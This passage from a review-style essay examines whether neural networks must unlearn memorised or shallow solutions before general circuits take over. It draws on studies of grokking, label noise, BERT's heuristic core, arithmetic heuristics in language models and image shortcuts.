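BatchNorm, which rescales each neuron's activity across a minibatch and then multiplies it by a learned weight, worked differently. The neurons with low ratios remained even in networks that no longer gave any of the wrong answers, but their learned weights were small. A network can apparently suppress a memorising circuit without removing it. Confirming that those neurons still held the stored answers would take a further test, such as increasing those weights.

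Smaller minibatches also made networks fit fewer wrong labels, even without explicit regularisation. This is better evidence for Pope's view of noise than the experiments that recorded only accuracy on unseen examples, because the share of wrong labels fitted directly measures memorisation. But the runs also differed in learning rate and number of steps. Networks trained with batches of 256 took 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, while those trained with batches of 8 took about 64,000 steps at about 0.0018, to keep the number of passes through the data roughly equal. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was more than five times as large with the smaller batches, and the longer training might account for some of the difference.

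### Rules and facts in a solvable model

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) offers an explanation, in a model simple enough to solve, of why a network can store hundreds of wrong answers without spoiling its answers to other sums. Each input is a list of d random numbers. A fraction 1 − ε of the training labels follow a rule, the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. The remaining fraction ε are facts, chosen at random to be 1 or −1. The data don't show which examples are facts. The researchers measure how many facts the learner recalls wrongly and, separately, how often it breaks the rule on new inputs.

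Their main learners predict a label by comparing the input with every training example. The similarity ρ of two inputs is their dot product divided by d. It is about 1 for an input and itself, and typically about 1/√d in size for two different inputs. When d is large, many standard learners of this kind behave as if they scored similarity by

K(ρ) = Aρ + Bρ².

If d is 10,000, two different inputs have a ρ of about 0.01 and a ρ² of about 0.0001. The B term therefore hardly connects different examples, but it counts in full when a training example reappears. It stores each example separately, while the A term combines evidence about the rule across examples.

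The learner minimises a squared loss plus a penalty on large weights, which has strength λ and acts like weight decay. Farné and colleagues prove that the rule is learned best when

λ = A(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − B,

or when λ is just above zero if this formula gives a negative number. With a fifth of the labels random and A = 1, the best λ is 1.45 − B, which gives these cases:

| Private storage B | Best penalty λ | Recall of facts | Error on new inputs |
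|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | Incomplete | Lowest |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | Incomplete | Lowest |
| 1.45 | Just above 0 | Perfect | Lowest |
| 3 | Just above 0 | Perfect | Higher |

Private storage and the penalty affect the rule only through their sum, so one can replace the other. Both stop the learner from bending the rule to fit random labels, but private storage also preserves the facts. When B is 1.45, forgetting the facts would bring no benefit. With more storage than that, the learner also stores too much of the rule-following data and learns the rule less well. Memorisation can therefore help or hinder the general solution in the same model, depending on how easy memorising is.

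A learner that recalls every fact also needs many more parameters than a linear one has. For the linear learner, B is zero, and in the cases that Farné and colleagues plot, no choice of penalty makes both errors reasonably small. With the hinge loss, another common classification loss, perfect recall always slightly reduces accuracy on the rule.

"Lowest" in the table means the lowest error these learners can reach, which may still be high. With a tenth of the labels random and about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, their lowest error was 20.8 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for the best possible method. With more data, the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it, even when the learner recalls every fact.

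The model describes finished solutions, and its loss has a single minimum, so it cannot show whether a network would get stuck on the way from a shallow solution to a general one. The learner's features are also fixed in advance. In a version with photographs, cats and dogs had correct labels and cars had random ones. Learners with fixed features again had to trade recall against generalisation, but deep networks that learned their own features greatly reduced this trade-off. The photograph version is easier in one respect, because cars look unlike cats and dogs, and a network could use that difference to separate the labels it must memorise from the rule.

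### A general circuit hidden by wrong labels

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested how much label noise a general circuit can withstand. They trained two-layer networks on half of the addition table modulo 113, using the logarithmic loss and with up to 80 per cent of the labels wrong. The networks still showed grokking, so the general circuit gained influence while the network was fitting all the wrong labels.

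Even with 80 per cent noise, the labels still provide strong evidence of the rule. The training set has about 56 sums for each true answer. Around 11 of them are labelled with that answer, and the other 45 are spread over 112 wrong labels, an average of less than one sum per label. A circuit that gives the same answer to all 56 sums would therefore match the most labels by giving the true answer, although it would still be wrong about most of them.

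At this noise level, the networks answered unseen sums poorly. To see whether they had learned the rule anyway, Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and kept only that frequency in its input and output weights. The filtered networks were almost perfect on unseen sums. The removed frequencies, tested as a separate network, still fitted many of the wrong labels but contributed little on unseen sums.

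The filter imposes waves on every neuron but not the phase relation that addition requires, so it does not create the addition rule by itself. For the network to add, the phases, or starting points, of the waves for the two inputs must sum to the phase for the output. Liu and Lu found that they approximately did. In another check, they replaced the neurons' activation function after training with one for which the wave solution is exact. Accuracy on unseen sums stayed the same or rose, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell.

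Accuracy jumped after filtering, as the takeover claim predicts. At lower noise, though, large enough networks got unseen sums right while still fitting every wrong label. Whether memorisation has to shrink seems to depend on its extent relative to the general circuit and the size of the network.

Liu and Lu also tried to divide the neurons into two groups without filtering them. They ranked the neurons either by the inverse participation ratio of their output weights or by strength, the largest contribution a neuron could make to any score. They added neurons from the top of the ranking and kept the number that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of correctly labelled sums. They added neurons from the bottom until the group fitted a chosen share of the wrong labels.

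In wide networks, the two groups did not overlap. The top group did better on unseen sums than the whole network, especially when few labels were wrong, but filtering gave a much larger improvement. The bottom group fitted the wrong labels, as it had to, because the researchers chose its size to make it do so. Filtering the top group helped less than filtering the whole network, so neurons outside the top group must also have carried part of the rule.

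This division is less tidy than the one Doshi and colleagues found. Their main network had a quadratic activation and a squared loss, which suit the wave solution well, and only 35 per cent of its labels were wrong. In Liu and Lu's networks, a single neuron could hold part of the rule in one frequency and part of a stored answer in the others. Deleting memorising neurons would therefore also damage the general circuit, even though the two computations are different.

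Liu and Lu also filtered a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer:

| Accuracy on | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled training sums | 100% | 98.1% |
| Wrong training labels | 100% | 36.8% |
| Unseen sums | 76.8% | 87.8% |

Before filtering, the transformer got all the correctly labelled training sums right but only about three quarters of the unseen ones. The general circuit should do equally well on both, so the difference suggests that the transformer had kept many stored correct answers. A general circuit can therefore become fairly accurate before the network has lost its memory of either kind of example. However, the transformer had not generalised fully, and it might have had to lose more of that memory to get the last quarter of the unseen sums right.

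### Generalisation in the inner layers

Wrong labels can similarly hide what an image classifier has learned. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained several types of image network with 20 to 100 per cent of the labels replaced at random. Except when all the labels were random, accuracy on new images typically rose early in training, peaked, and then fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels.

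The researchers then ignored each network's own output and classified new images from the activity in an inner layer. For each class, they found the main directions in which this activity varied across the training images with that label. They assigned a new image to the class whose directions came closest to its activity. This probe used the same corrupted labels as the network. With ten classes and 60 per cent of the labels replaced, about 46 per cent of the images labelled "cat" would still be cats and each other class would make up about 6 per cent, so the directions for "cat" would mostly reflect cats.

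For most networks, the probe's accuracy followed the network's own accuracy up to the peak. After that, the probe lost less accuracy than the network in the best layers and settled at a higher level. Memorisation had damaged the output more than the underlying features. Ketha and Ramaswamy also used a simpler, linear probe to rewrite the weights of the last layer. In many cases this improved accuracy on new images without further training.

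The probe also did well above chance on untrained networks with random weights, so part of its accuracy comes from the images and the probe rather than from anything the network learned. In a ResNet-18, a common image network, the probe on some untrained early layers beat the trained network's best accuracy when many labels were wrong. Rewriting the last layer is therefore stronger evidence, because it shows that the network itself could use the information. This result fits the takeover claim, except that these networks generalised first and memorisation took over the output later, so nothing had to be unlearned before general features could form.

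### Wrong answers built on right ones

Memorisation can also depend on the general circuit. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer to add two four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 sums they gave it, 5 per cent had answers in which every digit was wrong. They studied how it predicted the first digit, which largely determined whether the rest of the answer would be right.

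By step 4,000, the transformer gave the true first digit for almost all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong labels instead, and it ended with nearly perfect accuracy on both the training labels and unseen sums. This order is the reverse of grokking, since the general circuit formed before the network had memorised the wrong labels, and it kept working afterwards.

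Du and colleagues examined the trained transformer with the logit lens, which applies a network's output layer to an earlier layer to see what answer it would give at that point. For mislabelled sums, layer 2 gave the true first digit about 50 per cent of the time and the wrong label about 10 per cent. At layer 3, the figures were about 0 and 100 per cent, so the transformer was still working out the true answer and then replacing it with the wrong label.

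In one case, the training set gave 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. Before memorisation, one influential neuron was active for totals between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards it kept roughly the same pattern, but its activity for this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the earlier activity of neurons in the upper layers, the transformer lost most of its wrong answers, while its performance on unseen sums hardly suffered. The transformer had stored the memorised answers as small exceptions to existing patterns rather than in a separate list.

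A second task tested this dependence more directly. An eight-layer transformer learned facts about invented people, such as that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. It also learned to answer two-hop questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which combine two facts. The intermediate result, Drew, is called the bridge. The network has to find the bridge to answer an unseen question, but it only needs to recognise the question to repeat a memorised wrong answer.

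Du and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the bridge from the network's internal activity, then removed the directions those classifiers used. They repeated this until a new classifier was right less than 10 per cent of the time. For comparison, they also tried removing a random direction or the average bridge signal. Removing the classifiers' directions made the network worse at answering unseen questions, as expected. It also made the network substantially worse at repeating its memorised wrong answers, especially when done at layer 2. The effect on wrong answers was milder than on unseen questions, because the network had also tied each wrong answer to other parts of the question.

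The connections that mattered for general answers were often a subset of those that mattered for memorised ones, so deleting every connection that memorisation uses would destroy most of the general circuit. The reuse claim predicts the same damage, but on that claim general circuits build on memorisation, whereas these transformers built their memorised exceptions on an existing general circuit.

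### Stored facts as inputs to reasoning

A two-hop question, which requires combining two facts, also shows why a network can't always replace memorisation with a rule. The network can use a general rule to combine the facts, but no rule could produce the name of Adam's mentor. The network has to store that name so that the general circuit can look it up.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, studied delayed generalisation on two-hop questions. They created 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities and trained a transformer on all of them, along with two-hop questions built from only 38,000 of the facts. They then tested whether the network could answer two-hop questions involving the other 2,000 facts, which it had only seen alone.

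The network fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, test questions began to produce the right bridge in its middle layers, but its final answers to them became reliable only after a million steps. For the 38,000 facts it had practised combining, the network used this route from early in training. He and colleagues conclude that grokking connected the remaining facts to the existing route.

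They then added training questions that used each of the 2,000 facts once as a first step and once as a second step. Within 300,000 steps, the network found the bridge whenever it answered a test question correctly. The extra practice had removed most of the delay, though they had done nothing to the stored facts. This counts against the idea that the network's memory had to break up first, and suggests that the original training set did too little to teach the network to combine those facts.

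The network may still have had something to unlearn, because it could have memorised answers to the two-hop questions in its training set as well as single facts. He and colleagues did not measure whether those answers faded. A circuit that recalls them would be the shallow one in this task, since it can't help with a new combination of facts. Erasing the memorised single facts, however, would remove the general circuit's inputs.

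Accuracy alone again did not reliably show what the network had learned. When the added questions used the 2,000 facts only as second steps, accuracy on the test questions still rose late, as in grokking, but the network did not find the bridge in its middle layers. When the researchers trained it further, it also failed to combine new facts with old ones. Even the networks that did find the bridge could use a new fact straight away only as the first step. When the new fact came second, they found the right bridge but failed to complete the answer.

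All these networks reused the same weights at every layer. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, so an early layer may store a fact that later layers can't look up. He and colleagues note that standard transformers struggle to combine separately learned facts even after long training, and they do not claim that their findings apply to these models.

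## Evidence from language and image models

A memorised answer to 3 + 5 doesn't help with any other sum, but shallow rules for language and images are often right. Two sentences that share most of their words usually have related meanings, and a cow in a photograph is usually standing on grass. A network that dropped these rules would lose accuracy on most of its data, and better rules might need the same information. Shah also suspected that grokking is specific to unusual tasks with nothing useful between a memorised list and the full rule, so models of language and images test how far the arithmetic results extend.

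### Sentences that share words

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, studied a crude rule of this kind in BERT. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower task) to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, using a large collection of pairs called MNLI. Guessing "yes" when the sentences share many words works well on MNLI, so they also tested the model on HANS, a set of pairs designed to make this guess fail. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor".

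Accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off early in fine-tuning, while accuracy on the misleading pairs started to rise much later. The delay resembles grokking, except that the model first learns a crude rule instead of memorizing answers.

Bhaskar and colleagues froze the weights and gave every attention head and MLP layer a switch to see which parts of the model produced each kind of behaviour. Switching a part off replaced its activity with its average over the training data. They then used gradient descent to adjust the switches so that a fixed share of the parts was off and the rest matched the full model's predictions as closely as possible. They repeated the search with different random seeds to get twelve subnetworks of each size. None of the searches switched off an MLP layer, so the subnetworks differed only in their attention heads.

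With half the parts turned off, all twelve subnetworks scored within about three percentage points of the full model on ordinary pairs, but their scores on misleading pairs varied widely. Accuracy ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 per cent on conditional pairs, such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply "The actor ran". The subnetwork that did best on conditionals got only 19.5 per cent of the doctor-and-president pairs right, while another got 41.4 per cent of those right and 18.0 per cent of the conditionals. With 70 per cent of the parts turned off, the subnetworks still got about three quarters of ordinary pairs right but got almost all the misleading ones wrong.

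### A shared core of attention heads

Merrill and colleagues found that different neurons memorised and generalised on sparse parity, and that the network needed fewer neurons once it generalised. Bhaskar and colleagues found the opposite in both respects. Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads were in every subnetwork, including those that did not generalise at all. Twelve random subnetworks that each kept 30 per cent of the heads would share an average of 144 × 0.3¹², or about 0.00008 heads. The same nine heads appeared in subnetworks taken from the model just before it began to generalise. As the model's accuracy on misleading pairs rose, the number of parts needed to match it rose steeply, while the number needed for ordinary pairs hardly changed.

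Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them attend from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other. Others attend to the previous or next word, or to the marker between the sentences. These features are shallow because the presence of "doctor" in both sentences does not show who advised whom.

If the nine heads served only the crude rule, deleting them should make the model better at misleading pairs. Deleting some of them made it much worse, as these accuracies show:

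| Heads deleted | Ordinary pairs | Subject and object swapped | Misleading preposition | After "if" | After "believed that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| One outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Core head in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| That head and two more from the core | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |
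| Core head in layer 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 38.7% |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model generalised by adding heads that use the output of the shallow heads. This is the main evidence from a language model for the reuse claim, and it implies that deleting shallow components is a poor way to make a model more robust.

### How far the evidence for reuse goes

The deletions show what the finished model depends on, but the reuse claim is about training. If the claim is right, removing a model's shallow parts before it generalises should delay generalisation. To test this, an experimenter could take two copies of a model just before generalisation begins, delete the three most important core heads from the first and three other heads from the second, and continue fine-tuning both. The first copy might quickly grow replacements, though. The closest result so far comes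 from BERT's pretraining, where permanently suppressing an early attention pattern kept complex grammatical abilities from emerging.

It is also unclear whether the core heads are specific to the shallow circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment on the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and found eight shared heads. Five of these were also in the first core, and the two whose deletion did the most harm on this task were among the three most important on the first. The researchers suggest that these heads may have detected repeated words before fine-tuning began. In that case, the crude rule and the better one both used abilities that BERT already had, and the better rule was not built from the crude one.

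Another reason for caution about shared components is that two circuits can share a large component without sharing the computation inside it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, a newer language model, and found 17 components common to all six, 14 of them MLP blocks. It treats this shared core as possible general-purpose machinery, but it also found that circuits made of individual neurons were much more task-specific.

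Bhaskar and colleagues also report that deleting three core heads together does more damage than the three separate deletions added up, which they take as evidence that other heads build on the core. For swapped subjects and objects, the joint drop is 83 points and the separate drops add up to 76. For prepositions, the figures are 62 and 60. The pattern reverses for pairs with "if", where the joint drop is 13 points and the separate drops add up to 21.

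Deleting the core head in layer 10 raised accuracy on the pairs with "if" from 33 to 41 per cent, and the best half-size subnetwork reached 50 per cent on them. The full model therefore had an ability that some of its heads masked, as the takeover claim predicts. It also showed the dependence that the reuse claim predicts.

RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, gave comparable but weaker results. Its subnetworks shared 11 heads, and the most damaging single deletion lowered accuracy on misleading prepositions from 93.2 to 73.9 per cent. GPT-2, which predicts the next word, was harder to interpret. It handled only one type of misleading pair at all well, and on that type, removing more of the model raised average accuracy from 26.9 to 33.9 per cent. Deleting one of its shared heads raised the full model's accuracy from 47.4 to 57.6 per cent, and deleting another lowered it to 34.5 per cent. GPT-2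 may have learned crude rules for answering "no" as well as "yes". All three models are small by current standards, and Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with seven billion weights or more may generalise differently.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Larger models can do arithmetic without special training, so they might have replaced their crude rules with a general method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a method in four models released between 2021 and 2024, including Llama3-8B. They swapped activity between problems, as Zhang and colleagues did with attention heads, and found about 200 important neurons in each of 16 layers.

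Most of these neurons followed a narrow rule. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded, for instance, when the first number was even or fell within a certain range. An automated test matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

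A few overlapping rules can pick out one answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results that end in 8, and a third boosts results from 140 to 165. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158, the correct answer. Deleting 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a given problem brought accuracy close to zero, while deleting the same number of neurons with other rules reduced it much less.

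This method works on many unseen problems, so it is not a stored list, but its errors show gaps that a general circuit would not have. On problems that Llama3-8B got wrong, more rules applied than on those it got right, but their combined push towards the correct answer was weaker. The network that added modulo 113 also combined weak signals, but its signals all followed one formula.

To find out whether the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, neurons that already had their final role accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the rules' contribution to performance. Deleting the relevant neurons severely reduced performance at every checkpoint, which makes it unlikely that a different mechanism was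 working alongside them.

The rest of the contribution came from neurons whose role later changed or disappeared, but the model may have kept the same method. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which also used Pythia models, reports that a circuit's algorithm often stays the same during training while the components that carry it out change.

Pope expected partly general circuits to appear first and then combine. The first part of this fits Pythia well, but no general algorithm took over. This result does not test the strict claim, because we can't tell whether the narrow rules blocked a general circuit or whether training would not have produced one anyway. Nikankin and colleagues say that models might overfit to simple early strategies, and that it is unclear whether regularisation would help. They could not study the period before step 23,000, when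 the model was still poor at arithmetic. All four models also received numbers of up to several digits as single symbols, which makes the column method taught in schools hard to use. A model that receives one digit at a time might learn something different.

### Switching between shallow and general answers

A newer study, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that neither shallow nor general behaviour permanently replaces the other. It tested saved versions of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. In one test, the model sees three solved problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and is then asked for 68 − 60. It answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction.

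After training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the 32-billion-weight OLMo3 got 81 per cent of problems right when a tempting pattern competed with the right answer. At 2.19 trillion it got none right, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7 per cent. Each change took less than 1 per cent of the training up to that point. Accuracy changed smoothly on ordinary tests, which had no such competing pattern. Similar swings appeared on tasks that required a model to follow deliberately reversed labels in its input instead of the usual meaning of the words, and on puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer.

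Wen and colleagues believe that general circuits compete for limited capacity with shallow ones learned early in training, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which prevail. In support of this, they continued training OLMo3 from one checkpoint on selected data. Data from stretches in which the model had moved towards pattern-matching kept it there, while data from stretches in which it had moved towards subtraction pushed it towards subtraction. Noise from a single minibatch is unlikely to explain these swings, because one extra training step barely changed the model's answers, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

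The circuits were inferred from the models' answers, not located inside the models. Even so, it seems unlikely that OLMo3 lost its ability to subtract and rebuilt it within 20 billion tokens. More likely, both circuits survived and alternated in controlling the output. This fits the part of the takeover claim about control, but the shallow circuit apparently did not have to disappear, and it regained control after losing it. Larger models generalised more often but showed the same instability on harder tasks.

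### Delayed generalisation in a single pass

The arithmetic networks trained on each example thousands of times, whereas a large language model usually trains on most of its text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation under these conditions in ten saved versions of OLMoE, a model with seven billion weights. They counted a training passage as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each version to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

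The model memorised different passages at different times, and its accuracy on related test questions rose later. The delay was longer for material it memorised later, and progress in mathematics and code required more memorised text than progress in the other two subjects did. Li and colleagues call this local grokking, because there was no single moment when the whole model began to generalise.

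The way the researchers grouped test questions exaggerates how suddenly accuracy rose. They sorted the questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became consistently right, so accuracy within each group had to jump at about that checkpoint. The delay between memorisation and the rise in accuracy is more informative, although measuring it depends on matching test questions to training passages by similarity of meaning.

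"Memorised" also has a weaker meaning here than it does for the addition table. A model can have a low loss on a passage before training on it, because it can predict the text from what it learned elsewhere. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation. Some of the delay may therefore be between generalising to similar text and generalising to test questions.

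OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so researchers can compare the routes that different passages take. Early in training, nearly all passages took similar routes. The routes diverged as the model memorised the passages. Afterwards they converged again, most strongly in the early layers, but became more varied in the last layer.

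The convergence looks like separate solutions merging into shared ones, as Pope expected. The loss on the memorised passages stayed low as this happened, so there is no sign that the model had to forget them before reorganising. But this does not show that the old circuits survived, because training loss also stays low during cleanup in the small networks. Ten widely spaced checkpoints could also miss a brief disruption.

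Li and colleagues report strong correlations between the routes and test accuracy, many above 0.9 in absolute value. They used only checkpoints from after accuracy began its sustained rise. Several of the rank correlations are exactly 0.9487 or 0.9747, which are the values for four and five points, respectively, in perfect order except for one tie. The correlations therefore seem to rest on very few checkpoints, from a period when most properties of the model were changing steadily in one direction. The study did not test whether altering the routes changed generalisation.

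### Shared gradients and private ones

Mircea and colleagues report that shared gradients, an idea similar to Pope's argument from repeated pushes, can explain how circuits emerge in language models. Even slight agreement between examples could matter. Suppose every example's gradient has length 1, and any two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Each gradient then consists of a shared part of length 0.1 and a private part of length 0.995. Averaging over 10,000 examples leaves the shared part at 0.1 but shrinks each private part to about 0.0001.

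*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between gradients from different sets of questions. Sets with the same answer format had similar gradients even when the tasks differed, while gradients from sets with different formats had a similarity near zero. This held across model sizes and families, and throughout training. A multiple-choice question about chemistry may therefore change a model's weights in much the same way as one about history, because both require a single letter as the answer.

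The same gap in Pope's argument appears here, because repeated gradient updates could strengthen a circuit that gives answers in the right form before one that finds the right answer. But the finding does not rule out shared gradients as a source of general circuits, because a similarity that looks like zero on a chart could still be 0.01, which was enough in the calculation above.

Similar averaging may help to separate memorised text from general abilities in a finished model. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on a single memorised passage and 0 on all others, while a direction used by a shared ability has a curvature of 1 on every passage. Averaged over 10,000 passages, the memorising direction has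 a curvature of 0.01 and the shared one still has 1. An experimenter can therefore look for memorising directions among those that are flat on average, without knowing the general algorithm.

The paper edits a model's weights on this basis and gives an example in which the edited model reasons better about the expression "False or not (True) and False". The takeover claim would predict this improvement if memorising directions had been interfering with the model's logic. But one example is weak evidence, and an edit made after training cannot show that the model had to lose those directions to learn logic.

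### Shortcuts in images

In image classification, a crude rule that usually works is called a shortcut, or spurious correlation. Suppose a network that labels cows and camels has two signals at its last layer, one for the background and one for the animal's shape. Each signal is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. If the network gives the background a weight of 2 and the shape a weight of 1, a cow on sand scores −2 + 1 = −1, and the network labels it a camel even though it detected the cow's shape.

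*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes correcting such errors by retraining only the last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In the example, this would lower the background's weight towards zero, and the cow on sand would score about +1. The method assumes that ordinary training has already taught the network the features that matter. Ketha and Ramaswamy relied on the same idea when they rewrote the last layer of networks that had memorised wrong labels.

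When the method works, it supports the takeover claim, because the general features formed while the shortcut was at full strength and only their influence on the output had to change. However, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the groups of images where the shortcut fails, but that the retrained networks remain susceptible to the shortcut.

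*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes a case in which memorisation prevents a model from learning a general feature. It uses a simple classification task with a shortcut that works for most examples and a core feature that works for all of them. The model first learned the shortcut. When it could not memorise individual examples, it then learned the core feature and did well on the exceptions to the shortcut. When each example also had distinctive features of its own, the model used them to memorise the exceptions and did not learn the core feature, because doing so would no longer have reduced its training loss.

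A calculation with a squared loss, simpler than the paper's set-up, shows how memorising a few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training images have the usual background and 50 do not, the labels are 1 and −1, and the network learns the shape slowly. Using the background alone, the best weight is 0.9. This leaves an error of 0.1 on each usual image and 1.9 on each exception:

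| | Error on each of 950 usual images | Error on each of 50 exceptions | Average push towards using the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Background plus memorised exceptions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exceptions are a twentieth of the data but supply half of the push to learn the general rule. Once the network has memorised them, they no longer hold down the weight on the background, which rises to 1 and removes the error on the usual images too. This explains why memorisation can be more harmful here than in the label-noise experiments on the addition table, where no crude rule fitted the correctly labelled sums, so those sums kept pushing the network to learn addition.

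*The Pitfalls of Memorization* therefore comes closer to the strict claim than the last-layer method does, but the model got stuck only when it combined the shortcut with memorised exceptions. Without memorisation, it moved on from the shortcut during ordinary training, and nobody had to remove the shortcut first. A new last layer may be enough for a network that has learned the right features, but a network with no errors left to learn from needs something to prevent or undo the memorisation.

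The two results may differ less than they appear to, because the simple task supplies the core feature as an input. The model failed to use that feature, but the task does not test whether a deep network would fail to build it from pixels. Retraining the last layer of an image network that has memorised all its exceptions would help to distinguish a failure to use the feature from a failure to build it. If accuracy on new exceptions recovered, the network had built the general feature despite the memorisation. If it did not, the memorisation may have stopped the feature from forming.
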